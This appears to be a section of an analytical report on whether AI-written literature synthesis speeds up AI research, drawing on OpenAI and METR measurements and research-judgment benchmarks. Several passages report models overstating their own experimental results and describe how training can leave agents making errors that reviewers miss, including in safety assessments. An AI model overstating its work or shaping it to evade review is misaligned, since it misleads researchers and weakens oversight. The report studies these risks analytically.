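### How far this applies to AI research

The timings and error rates above come from economics, medicine, epidemiology and materials science. METR's pilot used an AI research task, but its participants were optimising code, and it compared two AI models with each other rather than with unaided work. It therefore doesn't measure how much time AI saves in reviewing the AI literature.

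The time savings measured in other fields may not carry over to AI research. The best-measured gains are in screening thousands of abstracts, which medical reviewers must do but most AI researchers seldom do before an experiment. An AI researcher is more likely to read a few dozen papers closely and work out whether their results are comparable. Among the studies covered here, only the Behavioural Insights Team timed that kind of work, and its figures come from two people using tools from early 2024.

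## What faster synthesis does for the pace of AI research

Suppose AI systems saved AI researchers most of the hours they now spend reading. The speedup in research would depend on how much of their work is reading and on whether better syntheses led them to run different experiments.

### Where synthesis comes into the work

The research group Epoch AI divides the work of developing frontier models (the most capable ones) into six phases. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how the company's researchers use coding agents, sorts the agents' output by these phases. The last column of the table, which isn't part of Epoch's list, gives examples of what a researcher might want from a synthesis in each phase.

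| Phase | What it covers | Use of a synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Which questions are open and what others have tried |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Earlier methods and how they failed |
| Build | Code and datasets | Code and data that already exist |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | Settings that worked for others |
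| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, external work | Whether a result agrees with other people's |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Related work |

Epoch's list of six phases mentions outside research only under analysis, but a synthesis probably matters most when researchers decide what to do, because a mistake then affects every later phase. No phase consists only of reading, so a record of working hours by phase wouldn't show how much time synthesis takes.

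### The limit on the speed-up

Let *s* be the share of research time that goes on synthesis, and *k* the factor by which synthesis gets faster. A project that used to take one unit of time now takes 1 − *s* for everything else and *s*/*k* for the synthesis, so the speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{1-s+s/k}.$$

If synthesis takes 10% of the time and becomes ten times faster, this gives

$$\frac{1}{0.9+0.01} \approx 1.10,$$

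and the whole project speeds up by about 10%. Even an instant synthesis would add only 11%, because the other 90% of the work takes as long as before. Computer engineers know this limit as Amdahl's law.

A tenfold speedup is optimistic once checking time is included. If a review takes 20 hours by hand and 11 hours with AI, including prompting and checking, the speedup is only 1.8 times. The table shows how much research as a whole would speed up in each case.

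| Share of time spent on synthesis | Cut from 20 hours to 11 | Ten times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 5% | 10% | 11% |
| 20% | 10% | 22% | 25% |
| 30% | 16% | 37% | 43% |

The share of research time spent on synthesis matters more than how much faster synthesis gets. The 10% is only an illustration, and a better figure has to come from people's working hours. OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), covers these in a section on where researchers allocate their time.

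Data on AI use are a poor substitute for data on how researchers spend their time. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) used software to sort more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to OpenAI's tools. Reading and learning made up 28% of the average scientist's research messages, according to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么* (2026), a Chinese report on the study. If reading and learning also took 28% of their time, making both instant would speed up their work by 39%. But a message can take a minute or an afternoon to act on, and people send more messages about tasks that AI does well. The scientists also came from seven fields, only one of which was computer science.

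Thomas Kwa of METR, giving his own opinion, applies similar reasoning to coding at Anthropic. If the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise code output only up to a limit. In one reader's restatement, that limit is double the original output if researchers spend half their time on other work. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

One weakness of any such limit is that each task's share of research time doesn't stay fixed. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more and more of researchers' effort and to become the main bottlenecks. If synthesis takes 10 hours of a 100-hour project and agents make everything else five times faster, the other work shrinks from 90 hours to 18, and synthesis rises from 10% of the total to 36%. Making synthesis ten times faster would then cut the total from 28 hours to 19,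 a speed-up of 47%, compared with about 10% if the other work had not sped up.

### How synthesis can matter more than its share of the time

The formula assumes that researchers run the same experiments as before, only sooner. A good synthesis should also change which experiments they run.

Suppose 30% of a group's experiments are uninformative, because someone has already run them or because they test an idea that others have ruled out. If better syntheses cut that share to 20%, the share of useful experiments would rise from 70% to 80%, a gain of about 14%. Combined with the 10% gain from faster reading, this would speed up research by about 26%.

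A synthesis system could save every user time and still slow down their field. If poor syntheses raise the wasted share from 30% to 40%, research becomes about 6% slower, even though reading takes a tenth of the time. The whole gain from faster reading disappears once the wasted share passes 36%.

These percentages are invented, and the real share of duplicated experiments would be hard to measure because researchers rarely publish failed ones. Researchers also repeat some experiments on purpose to check whether a result holds, and without these replications a synthesis would have little evidence of which findings are settled.

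A duplicated experiment in AI research wastes computing power as well as labour. OpenAI calls compute a limiting factor that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. Agents can write code for a hundred experiments in the time people once needed for ten, but the laboratory still has the same number of chips. Choosing which experiments to run then becomes a larger part of the job, and to choose well, researchers need to know what others have already found.

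AI companies seem to believe that information can speed up research by more than the reading time it saves. When METR investigated how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's reason, which was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is only indirect evidence, because companies also keep secrets out of habit. But the redactions do show a limit on any synthesis built from public sources, which can't warn a researcher that another laboratory has privately tried the same idea and given up.

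### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI reported in September that, as of mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running. An agent can run that long and produce nothing of use, so the figure doesn't mean three additional researchers for each human one, though Jungco (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* that it may sound that way. In the November data, the average had risen to 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

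Success rates are more informative. OpenAI estimated that between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those that would take four to eight hours.

OpenAI acknowledges that researchers were also delegating a different mix of tasks by October, which could account for part of the rise. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model for its users). If these were the only two types of task, and monitoring grew from one in five delegated tasks to one in two, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 52% even if the agents had not improved.

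Little of this evidence is directly about synthesis. In September, high-level planning was still a minimal share of the text that agents produced, which suggests that people were making most of the decisions a synthesis would inform. But the amount of text is a poor measure of influence, since a decision to drop a project may take one sentence and the project's code thousands of lines. It also leaves out reading. The RMIT team's best agent read about 80 tokens for each one it wrote, so an agent that spent all day reading papers would add little to the total output.

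The success rates may also leave out most literature work, because whether a summary of forty papers is right is usually a matter of opinion. For its September analysis, OpenAI used only tasks for which it could find a definite outcome, such as whether a script ran, and excluded those where its classifier was uncertain.

OpenAI's November measures of research output are lines of code changed, the number of experiments, and an index of its models' capability. A good synthesis could even lower the number of experiments, because researchers may cancel a planned test when they read that someone has already run it.

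OpenAI's data on technical help is probably its closest measure of synthesis. Researchers have been posting fewer questions in one of the main channels where they ask other teams for support, and one team has stopped holding office hours because attendance fell. A colleague already knows the answer to many such questions, so agents seem to be finding and explaining existing knowledge well enough that people ask each other less. However, these questions are about the company's own software, and a researcher learns within minutes whether the advice worked, while bad advice about the literature may take months to discover.

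OpenAI also interviewed researchers about where their ideas came from. According to The Rundown AI, the researchers credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, but said OpenAI's Codex agent had helped generate key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. They still criticised agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". One had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

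### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR assessed the pace of progress at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

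Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on this index 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI assistance explains about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025.

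*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the choices made in the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. METR had no comparison group that worked without AI. Most readers also have to take the 80% figure on trust, because it rests partly on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

If the estimate is right, faster reading can explain only a small part of the speed-up. If the pace is 1.9 times its old level and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.72 times its old level (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). For faster reading alone to do this, researchers would have had to spend at least 42% of their time reading before (1 − 1/1.72), even if reading now took no time. Nearly all the gain must therefore have come from faster coding and experiments or from better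 decisions. The public evidence doesn't separate these, and AI-written syntheses may have improved some of the decisions.

The index also measures well-specified tasks, and METR doesn't know how far the finding carries over to work without clear answers, such as choosing a research direction. In a second measure that comes closer to the whole job, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of the work from a broad prompt, with a person supervising. But part of the estimate rests on Claude's own ratings, and a task can be broad without involving any research literature.

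Surveying staff would not settle the question. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a survey of employees' model use gave little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's earlier research had also shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

METR now thinks it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by mid-July, though its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 20 update on publicly available models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

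The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz draws a stronger conclusion in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). He argues that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help, less than a year away. He stresses that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But he also notes that Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis, so outsiders can't check whether METR considered the judgment of what to work on next.

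### Can models judge which research is worth doing?

In LitReview Arena, the best AI system did worst on research suggestions. Tests that measure research judgment more directly have shown similar weaknesses.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which of each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on 60% is about ten percentage points, so the best model may have been only slightly better than chance. Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in November. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. A model that guessed at random would score below 50% about half the time, so the low score doesn't mean that Astra prefers bad research. Models improved a great deal at coding and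 mathematics between the two tests, but their ability to judge research proposals showed no sign of improving.

Picking the better of two proposals is also easier than thinking of a good one. Epoch AI tested the harder task in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) by asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The models ran experiments costing thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated the results.

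Two newer models, which already knew of the human method, did better but still did not fully solve the task. This is a small piece of evidence about the value of synthesis. Knowing the method probably helped, though the newer models may have done better simply because they were more capable. Even a perfect literature search evidently wasn't enough, since these models already had the most relevant fact in the literature.

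In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that people had already worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, but the combination of competent engineering and unacceptable research matches the complaints of OpenAI's interviewees. It suggests that, for a while, people who know the field will still have to judge whether the agents' answers are worth anything.

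### How overstated results spread

An overstated write-up does more harm once other people and systems read it. Suppose an agent tests a new training method, gets a small fraction of the expected improvement, and writes that the method "substantially improves" training. Its user posts the paper on arXiv. A research agent finds the paper and writes a synthesis reporting that the method works, in a sentence that would pass a citation check. A laboratory reads the synthesis and spends a month on the method. If it finds no improvement and doesn't publish that result, the original claim remains the only public evidence.

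Each retelling can make a claim stronger. In Singha Roy and colleagues' test, 27.4% of the main conclusions in reports by GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the seven systems, were materially misleading. If every round of synthesis distorted conclusions at that rate and nobody corrected any, 47% would be misleading after two rounds and 62% after three. Real syntheses also draw on original papers, which slows this down, and some errors would cancel out. Even so, errors can build up, so a system should go back to the original experiment instead of summarising summaries.

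Agreement between papers also becomes weaker evidence when AI systems write many of them. If three research teams work independently and each has a 20% chance of making a certain mistake, the chance that all three make it is 0.8%. If all three rely on the same model and the model causes the mistake, the chance could be as high as 20%. A synthesis that reports "three studies found" would look equally convincing in both cases. Readers need to know which models produced the studies, just as a medical reviewer needs to know whether three articles describe the same group of patients.

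OpenAI's release of mathematical results this autumn shows how much easier errors are to catch when people can check the work. The company published many manuscripts from an internal model on October 6. It withdrew three the next day, after someone found a sign error that undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. It also revised 14 others. A careful reader can identify a wrong sign as a definite fault, but an overstated sentence about a training method is less clearly wrong, so it can stay in the literature much longer. The Rundown AI expects that a surge of AI-generated research would force laboratories to spend more time on replication and review, which would offset some of the hours the agents save.

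### Safety research that is hard to check

The danger is greatest when a decision is based on the synthesis. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release has to combine many pieces of evidence, such as tests of the model's behaviour, studies of its internal workings and arguments about how it might behave in new situations. A safety assessment is therefore a kind of research synthesis, and an error in it may lead the developer to release a dangerous model.

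In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, argue that AI agents could make such errors more likely even if no agent tried to deceive anyone. Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, involves many "fuzzy" tasks that have no clear criteria for success and that people systematically misjudge. Agents' work on these tasks would contain errors that nobody notices. Even if every individual result were correct, someone could combine them wrongly and conclude that a system is safer than it is.

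People make mistakes on fuzzy tasks too, so the argument depends on why automation would be worse. Bowkis and colleagues give four reasons:

- Training rewards agents for work that reviewers accept. It removes the errors reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss.
- Agents may make mistakes unlike human ones, which reviewers have not learned to look for.
- An AI-generated solution may rest on arguments that people can't evaluate.
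- Agents may share weights, training data and training methods, so they are more likely than people to make the same mistake together.

Training could reduce an agent's errors while also lowering the share that reviewers catch. Suppose an agent starts with 100 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90, and 100 subtle ones, of which they catch 30. If training eliminates every error the reviewers catch, 80 remain, and 70 of those are subtle. The agent now makes far fewer mistakes, and reviewers find its work more convincing. But they now catch about 38% of its errors (30 of 80), down from 60% (120 of 200), assuming their detection rate for each type stays the same.

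The best argument for automating alignment research anyway is that not doing so may be worse. OpenAI says an automated AI researcher could also do safety research and help build defences against more capable AI. It also says it cannot assume that progress in alignment will keep pace with capabilities. If METR's estimate is right and capabilities at Anthropic are advancing at nearly twice their old rate, alignment researchers working at the old speed have about half as much time to prepare for each new level of capability. Refusing to use agents would avoid one source of error but leave safety research further behind.

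So the disagreement is mainly about which parts of the research to hand over to AI. An agent can run a thousand variants of a test for deception, and a person can confirm the results by rerunning a few. It is much harder to confirm that the tests together cover everything that matters. If agents ran the experiments and people stayed responsible for combining the results, research would still speed up by much of the possible gain. This would not remove the risk, because those people will increasingly rely on AI-written summaries of what the experiments found.

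Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must learn to do fuzzy tasks reliably, and name two leading approaches. One is generalisation, in which developers train agents on tasks people can check and hope the good performance carries over to tasks they can't check. The other is scalable oversight, in which AI helps people check work they could not judge alone. DeepFact's audits are a small example of scalable oversight. They could not catch an error that the expert and the AI verifier shared, which illustrates the fourth reason in the list. If the verifier and the author of a safety assessment were versions of the same model, they could easily share the errors that matter most.

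### What a forecaster can infer from synthesis scores

When a new system scores much higher on a synthesis benchmark, the time it saves is a reasonable starting point for adjusting a forecast of the pace of AI research, and the adjustment is usually small. Suppose that synthesis takes 10% of research time and that a review takes 20 hours by hand. With the old system, the review takes one hour of prompting and ten hours of checking. The new system cuts the checking to four hours. Synthesis is then 4 times as fast as by hand, up from 1.8 times, and research as a whole runs about 3% faster than it did with the old system.

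A higher score saves researchers time only if it means they have less to check. If a system makes half as many errors but its users can't tell which claims are wrong, they still have to check all of them and save little time. Scores for citation precision or accuracy are therefore weak evidence of faster research until someone measures how researchers change their behaviour. A coverage score is a better measure of how much work a system misses. Better coverage may speed up research by more than the hours saved on synthesis if it leads researchers to cancel experiments that others have already run.

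Low synthesis scores are weak evidence that research will stay slow. If METR's estimate is right, the pace of Anthropic's progress nearly doubled while the best available systems still overstated conclusions and missed many papers. These weaknesses could matter more later, because researchers will spend a larger share of their time on reading and deciding once agents have sped up coding and experiments.

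High scores would not show that AI systems can direct research, either. A system could find every paper, cite each one correctly and still do no better than chance on TASTE. A forecaster who cares about automated research should look for evidence of how well systems choose what to research. An evaluator could collect pairs of experiments that laboratories had proposed but not yet run, give a system only the literature from before then, and ask which experiment in each pair was more worth running. Once the laboratories had run both, experts could judge which had been more informative. The evaluator could also give the same pairs to researchers, and give half of those researchers an AI-written synthesis, to test whether it improved their choices.
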